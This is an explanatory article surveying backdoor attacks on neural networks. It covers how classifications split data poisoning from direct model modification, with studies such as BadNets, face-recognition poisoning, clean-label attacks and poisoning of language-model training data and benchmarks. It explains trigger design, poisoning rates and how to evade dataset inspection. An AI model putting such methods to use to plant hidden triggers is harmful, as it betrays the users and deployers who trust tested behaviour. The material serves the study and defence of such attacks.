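# Data poisoning and direct model modification as the first division in classifications of backdoor attacks

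## What a backdoor is and where it can enter a model

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger may be a patch in an image, a pair of glasses on a face or a phrase in a text. Without it, the model behaves as its owner expects. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. A common classification first divides backdoor attacks by whether the attacker poisoned the data the model learned from (data poisoning) or changed the model itself (direct model modification). An attacker can interfere with anything that goes into making a model, so whether these two categories cover every attack depends on how models are made.

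### A stop sign with a sticker

For example, in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that finds and labels traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, and a dataset of 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on both the originals and the copies. It learned to read signs, but also to label a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

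Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The network with the backdoor averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for one that the team trained without a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It was 90.3%, so the network labelled about nine in ten stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Pictures of a bomb and a flower also worked as triggers, with success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%, and the network with the flower backdoor was slightly more accurate on clean images than the one without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside a digital image, but not how often it would work on a road.

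An attacker may also accept any wrong label instead of aiming for a specific one. In a version of the experiment with this goal, the backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, so the drop was not simply due to the sticker hiding the sign.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Papers compute it slightly differently. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set, while *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models of tabular data, divides it by the number of clean examples. Ten poisoned examples among ninety clean ones give a rate of 10% by the first method and about 11% by the second, but the difference is negligible at low rates. In an experiment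 on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a larger share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

### Why a test on clean inputs misses it

Someone who gets a model from elsewhere will normally test it on held-out examples and accept it if its accuracy is high enough. Those examples are ordinary road signs without the yellow square, so the test measures only clean accuracy, which the attack barely changes. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues tried all ninety ways of making a network classify one digit as another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was lower.

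In the road-sign results, average accuracy was 89.3%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in the network with the bomb trigger. A tester who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. But a drop in one class has many possible causes, and most buyers have no honestly trained version of the model to compare it with, since they usually rely on a supplier because they can't train one themselves.

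As Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, the backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears. Accuracy on held-out clean samples therefore cannot reveal it, however many samples the test includes. Testing on triggered inputs would expose the backdoor, but the tester would have to know the trigger, which the attacker chooses freely and keeps secret.

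Unlike backdoor attacks, conventional poisoning attacks try to make a model worse overall, which shows in its test scores. Adversarial examples are inputs with a small change that fools a model trained without tampering. The attacker usually has to compute a new change for each input and can exploit only the weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness, and can use the same kind of sticker on every stop sign.

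### From data to weights

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer i computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by the weights w_i, adds the biases b_i, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to the result. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it processes inputs. In everyday use, "weights" means both.

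The architecture defines the model's calculation by setting how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, how they connect, and which φ they use. A person usually chooses it before training starts. A checkpoint is a file of weights saved during or at the end of training. People who download a model download a checkpoint, often with the code for its architecture. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a large amount of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on additional data to fit the model to a particular task.

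One line of notation holds these pieces together:

θ = A(D; f, r)

Here θ stands for the trained weights, D for the training data, f for the architecture, A for the training procedure and r for its randomness. The deployed model f_θ is the architecture f with the weights θ, and f_θ(x) is its output for the input x.

In textbook form, A searches for the weights that minimise the total loss, Σ L(f_θ(x_i), z_i), where z_i is the correct label for the training input x_i and L measures how far the network's output is from that label. Gu and colleagues note that this problem is hard to solve optimally and that practitioners rely on heuristic methods instead. If training always found the single best set of weights for a given loss, the data and the architecture would determine the result, and A and r would not need their own symbols. In practice, the result also depends on the step size, the number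 of examples per step, and the code that loads the images and computes the loss. It depends on chance as well, through the random initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

Fine-tuning applies the same formula to new data, but starts from the earlier θ instead of random numbers. When the earlier θ comes from someone else, the new weights depend partly on it.

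In the same notation, let T(x) be the input x with the trigger stamped on it and y_t the answer the attacker has chosen. The attacker wants weights θ′ for which f_θ′(x) nearly always equals f_θ(x) on clean inputs, while f_θ′(T(x)) = y_t. *CatBack* states the second condition for every x. Real attacks meet it on a share of inputs called the attack success rate.

### Where an attacker can interfere

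Every letter in the formula is a possible point of entry, and so is the finished θ.

| What the attacker changes | What the victim ends up running | Place in the two-way division |
|---|---|---|
| the data D | f with the weights A(D′; f, r) | data poisoning |
| the procedure A | f with the weights A′(D; f, r) | neither |
| the randomness r | f with the weights A(D; f, r′) | neither |
| the weights θ, after training | f with edited weights θ′ | direct model modification |
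| the architecture f | f′, with weights trained for it or carried over from f | direct model modification |

The stickered stop signs are a change to D. Even if nobody has tampered with the training code, the trained model will still contain the backdoor, because the code processes the poisoned examples the same way as the others.

A backdoor can enter through the training code while the stored data stays unchanged, so inspecting the dataset on disk would not reveal it. *CatBack* describes "code poisoning", in which the attacker modifies the training pipeline, or the part of it that loads the data, so that it adds the trigger to some of the examples as they are fed to the network. Gao and colleagues observe that deep-learning frameworks rely on third-party software packages that are hard to audit. An attacker who compromises one of these packages doesn't need to see anyone's data or architecture,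 and could reach more victims than by any other route.

The evidence on r is more limited. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites the Dropout Attack, in which an adversary manipulates the randomness of dropout to lower the model's accuracy, precision or recall on chosen classes. The attack shows that whoever controls the random choices in a training run can push θ in a chosen direction, but it is not a backdoor in the sense used above because the damage occurs without a trigger.

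Changes to θ come after training. The attacker may alter the weights in a checkpoint before the victim downloads it, or change them later. Gao and colleagues describe attacks that use hardware faults to flip individual bits of the weights once a running program has loaded them into memory. Inspecting the model before deployment cannot catch these attacks because the weights have not yet been changed.

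Gu and colleagues illustrate a backdoor in f with a thought experiment. A second, small network beside the road-sign classifier detects the yellow square, and an added final layer overrides the classifier's answer whenever the square appears. The original classifier does not have to change. Their own attacker could not do this because the customer had specified the architecture and would notice an extra part, so the backdoor had to fit into the weights of the existing network. An attacker with access to the model's design or its training environment does not face this obstacle, and NIST lists architectural backdoors as a separate type of attack.

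According to *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026), known ways of planting a trigger typically rely on either poisoning the training dataset or "direct manipulation of model weights or architecture". In the notation here, this division separates changes to D from changes to θ or f. It leaves out changes to A and r. For example, an attacker who rigs the data loader alters neither the dataset nor a trained model.

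One can stretch either heading to cover such cases. The rigged loader is perhaps data poisoning, since it feeds poisoned examples to the network, although cleaning the dataset does not stop it. NIST defines model poisoning as an attempt to directly modify the trained model, yet it classifies the Dropout Attack, which works during training, as a supply-chain form of model poisoning. *CatBack* gives code its own heading next to data and model, which seems cleaner, at least for A.

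An attacker can also alter the input x, which does not appear in the formula for θ. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts "inference-time injection", which means applying a trigger when the model is already in use, as a third kind of entry. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger activates something that had to get into the model earlier. Cerreta and Costa present an attack with no earlier step. Their program queries an unmodified classifier and searches for alterations of the input that make its answers track some other property, such as which letter an image shows when the classifier was built for digits. They also call this a backdoor, but it changes neither the ingredients of the model nor the finished weights. It therefore does not fit a division based on which of these the attacker altered, and it is closer to adversarial examples.

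The notation also doesn't show who made the change. Gu and colleagues had in mind a hired trainer who poisons the customer's data, but who also runs A and delivers θ, and so could have altered any of the three. A stranger could instead add the same stickered stop signs to a public collection of road images without ever seeing the network trained on them. Both attackers produce the same D′ and, with everything else equal, the same weights.

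## How surveys and standards divide backdoor attacks

Of eight surveys, benchmarks and official taxonomies from 2020 to 2025, only one starts by dividing backdoor attacks into data poisoning and direct model modification. This division puts a stranger who uploads pictures of stop signs with stickers on them in the same category as a hired trainer who secretly adds such pictures to a customer's data, although the trainer has far more power.

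### Works that start with data poisoning, or seem to

*Backdoor Learning*, by Li and colleagues, divides backdoor attacks into poisoning-based and non-poisoning-based attacks. In a poisoning-based attack, the attacker modifies some of the training examples, and the model learns the backdoor from them. Non-poisoning-based attacks embed the backdoor in a way "not directly based on data poisoning". They are either weights-oriented, where the attacker changes the model's parameters without training on poisoned samples, or structure-modified, where the attacker adds or replaces part of the network.

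*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a software library for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. It also divides attacks into two classes, based on threat models, which are sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker can manipulate only the training data. In a "training controllable" attack, the attacker controls both the data and the training process, and can therefore work out the trigger and the weights together.

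The alternative to data poisoning here is therefore a stronger attacker who may also poison data. Of the 20 attacks in the library, Wu and colleagues mark 12 as data poisoning, seven as training controllable and one, Marksman, as both. They list Poison Ink under data poisoning in their text but mark it as training controllable in their overview of the 20. None of the 20 edits a finished model's weights or architecture without training, and the division has no category for direct model modification.

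*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides existing attacks into data poisoning and model manipulation in its introduction, but the review itself is organised in four parts. The first two cover pre-trained models that the victim will adapt, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The third covers attacks on the final model during its training, and the fourth covers large language models. The review also uses "model manipulation" broadly, to include both tampering with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and changing the loss function, which an attacker can do without editing any weights.

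### Works that start elsewhere

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) divides attacks by how much of the training process the attacker controls. Under full control, the attacker trains the model and can poison the data, change labels, and choose the loss function and training settings. Under partial control, someone else trains the model, and the attacker can interfere only with data collection and sometimes labelling. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also change a model's weights or architecture directly, but they exclude these methods, citing their lack of flexibility and "limited interest".

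Gao and colleagues sort attacks by pipeline stage and attacker capability into six attack surfaces: code poisoning, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, and attacks after deployment. Several of these include both data poisoning and direct model modification. A malicious training service can poison the data, alter the model or do both, and so can a participant in collaborative learning, where many parties train a model together.

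Not all of this literature contrasts data poisoning with direct model modification. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that require only changes to the training data from attacks that also require changes to the inputs after deployment. Backdoor attacks make up the second group, since someone has to present the trigger to the model. This division separates backdoors from other attacks but does not distinguish backdoors by how they were inserted. An edited checkpoint would in any case fall outside the paper's subject, which is the security of datasets.

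The broadest scheme is the NIST taxonomy that includes the Dropout Attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) first separate predictive from generative AI, then sort attacks on predictive systems by objective: making the system unavailable, causing wrong output, or extracting private information. Their index adds supply-chain attacks as a fourth heading. This order suits a document that also covers the theft of training data and attacks on chatbots.

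Data poisoning and model poisoning appear further down. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. These definitions resemble the two-way division, but the examples don't quite fit it. Vassilev and colleagues write that most model poisoning attacks target federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and send updates to a server that merges them. A malicious participant influences a model that is still in training, so this is an attack on the training process rather than an edit to finished weights. The index for predictive AI lists model poisoning three times, under availability, integrity and supply chain. Architectural backdoors appear in the section on backdoor poisoning,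 which also includes the example of stop signs with stickers.

The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* classifies attacks along several axes in parallel, including the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor.

| Work | Year | Top-level classes | Stated criterion | Data poisoning against direct modification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2020 | Code poisoning, outsourcing, pretrained, data collection, collaborative learning, post-deployment | Pipeline stage and attacker's capability | No |
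| Li and colleagues | 2020 | Poisoning-based, non-poisoning-based | Characteristics of the attack method | Yes |
| Goldblum and colleagues | 2020 | Attacks on training only, attacks on training and testing | Whether the attacker needs access to inputs after deployment | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 2022 | Full control, partial control | Attacker's control over training | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2023 | Pre-trained model with fine-tuning, the same with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, final model with training, large language models | Attacker's capability and affected stage | Only in the introduction |
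| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Data poisoning, training controllable | Threat model | No, despite the shared name |
| Vassilev and colleagues | 2025 | For predictive AI: availability, integrity, privacy, supply chain | Mainly the attacker's objective | Only at a lower level |
| *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* | 2025 | Several parallel axes | Injection stage, among others | Not as the first division |

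One of the eight works begins with this division, or three on a generous count that includes the two threat models of BackdoorBench and the opening statement of Cheng and colleagues. These works do not support the idea that most surveys begin with this division, though a wider search could change the proportion. The division may owe some of its reputation to introductions, where authors need to summarise the field in a sentence. Cerreta and Costa use it this way in a paper about one new attack.

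### The same attack in different classes

Classifications differ widely in how they treat the TrojanNN attack. The attacker starts with a trained model and computes a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons. The original training data are usually unavailable, so the attacker reconstructs substitute examples from the model, then retrains part of the network on these examples with and without the trigger. The victim then downloads the retrained model.

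Li and colleagues discuss this attack under poisoning, which fits because the network learns the backdoor from triggered examples. Wu and colleagues mark it as training controllable, and the attacker does run the retraining. Gao and colleagues place it under pretrained models and add that it belongs to outsourcing to some extent. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as model poisoning, since the attacker modified a trained model. All four descriptions are accurate, but they are based on different criteria.

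The same disagreement applies to two other attacks. WaNet uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger, and Blind adds the backdoor through the code that computes the loss. Li and colleagues classify both as poisoning-based, while Wu and colleagues classify them as training controllable. Gao and colleagues treat tampering with loss code as a separate attack surface.

Surveys classify BadNets differently. Gao and colleagues go by the power the attacker had in the original paper. Gu and colleagues described a hired trainer there, so Gao and colleagues list the attack under outsourcing, and also under pretrained models. Wu and colleagues go by the least power the attack requires, and list it as data poisoning because someone who can only alter data could carry it out. Li and colleagues note that BadNets can occur whether the victim adopts someone else's dataset, training platform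 or model, so the original scenario is a poor guide to where a defender might encounter it.

### Three criteria behind the classes

Most of these disagreements come down to three criteria: what the attacker alters, who runs the training, and what the victim receives.

Li and colleagues divide backdoor attacks by what the attacker alters, meaning the part of the model's making that differs from an honest version. The attacker can alter any of the ingredients in θ = A(D; f, r) or the finished weights θ. The distinction between data poisoning and direct model modification uses the same criterion.

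Another criterion is who runs the training, meaning who executes A and can choose its settings. This may be the victim, a hired service, a supplier working before the victim is involved, or a group of participants in federated learning. Guo et al. and Wu et al. divide attacks mainly by this criterion. An attacker who runs the training can alter several things at once, but running it doesn't determine which of them the attacker alters.

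The victim may receive a dataset, a software package, a set of updates or a trained model from someone else. Several of the attack surfaces in the scheme of Gao and colleagues depend on which of these the victim receives. So do the first two parts of the review by Cheng and colleagues, where the victim starts from someone else's pre-trained model.

| Case | What the attacker alters | Who runs the training | What the victim receives |
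|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts stickered stop signs online | Data | Victim | Dataset |
| A hired trainer adds the same images | Data | Attacker | Trained model |
| An attacker rigs the loss code in a public package | Procedure | Victim | Software |
| An attacker retrains a public model with TrojanNN | Data for the retraining, and through it the weights | Original developer, then attacker | Trained model |
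| An attacker edits an honest developer's checkpoint | Weights | Honest developer | Trained model |
| A participant in federated learning sends malicious updates | Updates to the shared weights | Many participants and a server | Updates |

The two-way division classes the hired trainer's attack as data poisoning and the checkpoint edit as direct model modification, although both give the victim a trained model. It also classes the stranger's attack as data poisoning, although only the stranger's victim ever holds the poisoned images. A victim normally knows who was supposed to run the training and what was delivered. The division depends instead on what the attacker altered, which is harder to find out than either.

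### Capability and the published record

Dividing attacks first by whether they poison data is useful partly because it roughly indicates what access an attacker needs. At one extreme, someone who can only post images to a website can poison data but can't edit a company's weights. At the other, someone who intercepts a checkpoint can edit it without having seen the training data.

A defender can't reliably infer from the label "poisoning" how much access an attacker had. For example, Li and colleagues classify an attack by Zhong and colleagues as poisoning. The attack uses a faint pattern as the trigger. In one experiment with small colour photographs, the attacker put ten poisoned images into every batch of 128, the group of examples that the training code processes in a single step. The attack success rate exceeded 98%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.5%. As Guo and colleagues point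 out, an attacker who only contributes data can't control how many poisoned images each batch contains, because the trainer decides which examples go into a batch.

Li and colleagues base their taxonomy on the properties of the methods, and contrast their work with surveys that classify attacks "simply by the adversary capabilities".

A more practical reason for the division is that researchers have studied data poisoning more than other methods. Li and colleagues call poisoning the most straightforward and widely adopted way to create a backdoor. They use eight headings for poisoning-based attacks on images and video, while their section on non-poisoning attacks describes nine attacks in total. They also discuss one of those nine, which adds small perturbations to a clean model's weights, under optimised triggers for poisoning. Gao and colleagues likewise found relatively few studies of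 code poisoning and of attacks after deployment.

However, how often researchers publish an attack is weak evidence of how often anyone would use it. Poisoning an image dataset takes little equipment, while flipping the right bits in a running computer's memory takes specialist skill. The need for that skill may deter criminals as well as researchers, but not every neglected attack requires it. Code poisoning, for example, has had little study despite the number of victims it could reach. The selection of attacks in BackdoorBench isn't an independent measure either, because its makers chose attacks that are easy to implement and reproduce.

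A first division is also uninformative when most recorded attacks fall into one class. Under Li and colleagues' criterion, probably all 20 attacks in BackdoorBench would count as poisoning, so distinguishing them would require another criterion.

### One formula for poisoning

The strongest theoretical reason is that poisoning-based attacks share a mathematical description. Li and colleagues write them as one optimisation problem. With τ for the trigger and P for the part of the training data D that the attacker poisons, their formula becomes

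min over τ and θ of R_s(D∖P) + λ₁R_b(P) + λ₂R_p(P)

Here D∖P is the training data without the poisoned part. The standard risk R_s is the share of these clean examples that the model gets wrong. The backdoor risk R_b is the share of examples in P for which the model fails to give the attacker's chosen label when shown the trigger. The perceivable risk R_p is the share of poisoned examples that a person or a program could detect as malicious. The non-negative weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much a working backdoor and a well-hidden trigger count compared with clean accuracy.

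In these terms, an attack succeeds when all the risks that matter to the attacker are low. R_s and R_b count errors, so they change in jumps, and an algorithm can't follow their slope towards a better solution. In practice, attackers replace them with a smoother loss of the kind used in ordinary training.

BadNets is the special case with a fixed trigger, λ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = |P|/|D∖P|, where the bars mean the number of examples. Suppose there are 90 clean and ten poisoned examples, so that λ₁ is 10/90, or 1/9. If the model makes e_c errors on the clean examples and e_p errors on the poisoned ones, the formula gives

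e_c/90 + (1/9)(e_p/10) = (e_c + e_p)/90

Minimising this is the same as minimising the total number of errors on the mixed dataset, which the victim already tries to do in ordinary training. BadNets therefore works without any change to the training code, because a victim who trains on the poisoned examples unknowingly pursues the attacker's goal too.

Changing the settings gives other types of attack. If λ₂ is infinite and any change to an image larger than some bound ε counts as detectable, the attacker can use only triggers within that bound. Li and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would make small changes the detectable ones, but their definitions make the intended meaning clear. An attack is optimised if the attacker can choose among several triggers and non-optimised if only one is possible. The attacker may want the same label for every triggered input, or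 a different label for each class, such as the next digit up. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so checking the dataset for mislabelled images does not reveal them.

The formula does much less to define the boundary of the class, because it minimises over both τ and θ without specifying who does the minimising. An attacker who only posts images chooses the trigger and the poisoned examples, and the victim's training then determines θ, whereas an attacker who runs the training can choose the trigger, the examples and θ together. Li and colleagues allow for both cases, saying that the trigger and weights can be optimised simultaneously or separately. Wu and colleagues make this difference their first division.

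Some attacks in the poisoning class don't fit the formula. Li and colleagues include one that creates a backdoor by changing only the order of the training examples. There is no poisoned subset P, so R_b(P) and R_p(P) have no examples to measure. The attack alters the training process, and classing it as clean-label poisoning is hard to justify from the formula.

An attacker who edits weights also wants low error on clean inputs and reliable behaviour on triggered ones. In a bit-flipping attack described by Gao and colleagues, the attacker computes an optimised set of malicious weights, then compares it with the original set to find which bits to flip. The first two terms of the formula could describe that search, with test images in place of the training data. Those terms express the requirements for a successful backdoor, which an attacker can also meet without poisoning.

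No comparable formula defines the non-poisoning class. It includes bit flips, inserted networks, replaced subnetworks and added conditional logic. In another of its attacks, the attacker trains the model on a public task and a hidden one together, and the hidden task appears only after a secret rearrangement of the weights, so even the absence of training is not common to the whole class. Its members share only that Li and colleagues did not consider them poisoning. A class defined by exclusion can be useful for arranging a survey, but a defender learns almost nothing about where to look from knowing that an attack belongs to it.

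### Defences designed with poisoning in mind

Li and colleagues report that existing defences mostly target poisoning-based attacks. If so, defenders might be able to use the first division to judge whether the available tools apply, which would be a good reason to keep it.

Their own list of defences complicates this. It has seven groups of empirical defences, which are based on observed behaviour and carry no mathematical guarantee. Only two depend on access to the training run or its data. One filters suspicious examples out of the dataset, and the other limits the influence of poisoned examples during training. The other five change or filter inputs, repair the model, reconstruct a possible trigger, or examine the model for signs of a backdoor. A defender can try these without seeing a poisoned training example.

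Guo and colleagues point out that when the attacker trains the model, the user cannot inspect the training dataset and has to examine the model or its inputs. This is true whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights. Guo and colleagues' division by control over training is therefore more useful for deciding whether dataset filtering is possible than a division by what the attacker altered.

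Poisoning could still matter less directly to the other five groups, because their designers relied on regularities seen in known attacks. One method removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, based on the observation that neurons involved in a backdoor are usually dormant until the trigger appears. Training on poisoned data may tend to produce that pattern, but an attacker who chooses the weights directly does not have to reproduce it.

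## Data poisoning by an attacker who never touches the training run

In the pure case of data poisoning, the attacker can only add examples to data that someone else will train on, for instance by posting photos of stop signs with stickers on them online. The attacker chooses a set P of poisoned examples. The victim collects the clean data D, picks the architecture f, runs the training procedure A, and gets the weights A(D ∪ P; f, r). The attacker sees neither A nor these weights. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison all of the data, while an attacker who doesn't control the training has to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid alerting the builder.

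### Why ordinary training learns the trigger

Suppose the training data include an image of a stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit". At first the network classifies it as a stop sign, so the loss on this example is high, and the next training step adjusts the weights to make "speed limit" more likely. If the step changed how the network responds to red octagons, the network would misclassify clean stop signs, and later steps would undo the change. Linking the yellow square to "speed limit" lowers the loss on the poisoned examples without raising it on the clean ones, which have no yellow square, so this link grows stronger over many steps.

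A much simpler model than a neural network makes the point more exactly. Suppose a classifier computes the probability that an image belongs to the attacker's chosen class as

p = σ(w·x + vt)

Here x describes the ordinary content of the image, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight v is the strength of the backdoor. With the standard loss for this kind of model, step size η and B examples per step, one training step changes v by

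Δv = (η/B) Σ (y_i − p_i) t_i

where y_i is 1 if example i has the attacker's label and 0 if it does not. A clean example has t_i = 0 and contributes nothing. A poisoned example has t_i = 1 and y_i = 1, so it contributes 1 − p_i, which is positive until the model already gives the attacker's answer. Over one pass through the data, v therefore rises by η/B times the sum of 1 − p_i over the poisoned examples. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in that sum, although training on them does affect each p_i. In a real network the trigger and the ordinary content share weights, so clean examples can weaken the backdoor. Still, the calculation suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

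Benign examples also keep the backdoor hidden. With too few of them, a model may learn to misbehave with or without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model that can call software tools, with different amounts of poisoned and benign data. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from data with at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the planted behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

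### A face-recognition system and a few dozen photographs

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) defined this weak attacker by contrast with a stronger one. They wrote that someone with direct access to a learning system could embed a backdoor by changing its parameters or architecture. Their weak attacker doesn't know the architecture, the weights or the clean training data, and can add only a small number of training examples. This contrast closely resembles the two-way division, but Chen and colleagues used it to compare how much access the two attackers need. The weak attacker may even be an employee, since one dishonest member of the data collection team would be enough.

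Chen and colleagues imagined a company that uses face recognition to control who enters its building. The attacker wants the system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for an employee with wide access. The researchers used a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The attacker's images came from a separate part of the dataset, so the attacker never saw the victim's clean training images. The researchers then trained a recognition network called DeepID from scratch on the attacker's and victim's images together.

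| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with slight random noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training and solid in use | 57 | above 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training and solid in use | 57 | 7.25% |
| Random pattern blended over the whole image | 115 | 97.43% |
| Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image | 115 | 83.00% |

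With five poisoned images, the attack worked in all ten repetitions, but only for near-copies of a single photograph, whereas the sunglasses worked on faces in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that the purple pair did better than the black frames because it covered more of the face, making its link to the label easier to learn. With 577 poisoned images, every pair they tried succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the sunglasses experiments, accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

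The 57 poisoned images made up less than one in 10,000 of the dataset, but the network could process each one many times during its 450 training passes, a number the attacker did not control.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles, and tested each person on a network whose poisoned data did not include that person's photographs. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. Five people are too few to estimate how often such a trigger would work at a real door.

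### What the attacker cannot control

The victim's choice of network can help or hurt the attack. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments on VGG-Face. Someone else had already trained its first 37 layers on clean faces, so only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. The Hello Kitty trigger needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass 90%, up from 230 on DeepID, while the random pattern needed only 11, down from 115. An attacker who can't see the network therefore can't tell in advance which trigger will work well on it.

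The attack's success also depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a benchmark, or a training dataset that raises scores on one, to give developers a reason to train on the poisoned data. When the developer trained the model to reproduce the answers in the data, the attack success rate was between 82.33% and 100% in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate never exceeded 30%. They ran each combination once, so the figures don't show how much the rates vary by chance. When another language model rewrote the examples before training, as some developers arrange, triggers made of rare tokens disappeared completely, but a trigger that put parentheses around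 the answer options survived every time.

An attacker who posts text on the open web faces a further problem, because the text may never enter a training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into stored copies of pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far survived the filters for quality and language. The overall chance is

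0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% per page attempted. Text in automated advertisements did not get through at all, because the converted pages don't contain it.

Attackers also have more certain routes. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a lapsed address decides what later downloaders receive from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), such an attack can poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60.

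### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Chen's attacker changes labels, so anyone who looked through the poisoned sunglasses images would find many different faces under one name. A clean-label attack uses only images that already belong to the chosen class. This makes the backdoor harder to teach, because a network can recognise a frog with a sticker, labelled "frog", by its ordinary frog features and gains little from learning the sticker.

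Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark first released in 2020, tested two ways around this. In one, the attacker computes a small change to the frog picture that makes an already trained network misclassify it, and then adds a patch. The ordinary features have become less reliable, so the patch is a more useful clue to the label. The other method keeps the patch out of the training data. Let g(x) be the list of numbers with which a network represents the image x internally, x_b an ordinary frog picture, and x̃ a picture from another class with the patch on it. The attacker looks for the poisoned image

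x_p = argmin ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖², subject to ‖x − x_b‖_∞ ≤ ε

The constraint keeps each pixel of x_p within ε of the same pixel in the frog picture. A person sees x_p as a correctly labeled frog, but the network's representation of it is close to that of the patched picture. Training on x_p teaches the network to classify that representation as "frog", so it later classifies patched pictures as frogs too.

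Both methods need a network for their calculations. An attacker who can't see the victim's network has to use a substitute and hope it is similar. Clean-label attacks therefore fit pure data poisoning less well than label-changing attacks do.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original experiments, the first method succeeded 86% of the time and the second 69%. The second method's success rate fell to as little as 18% when they changed the victim's network to ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the original. Training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, a routine practice, made every attack they tested much less effective. Some of the supposedly clean images in the earlier literature were also visibly distorted, and success dropped when the benchmark limited the changes to 8/255 of the pixel range.

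The two methods succeeded in 1.00% and 2.67% of trials under standard conditions, with 500 poisoned images in the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set and a network trained from scratch. These results are strong evidence that those two attacks are not practical threats. They provide little evidence about label-changing attacks like Chen's, which the benchmark did not include.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the habit of stating the amount of data an attacker can poison as a percentage of the dataset. When they kept the poisoning rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, attack success showed no consistent trend.

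### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

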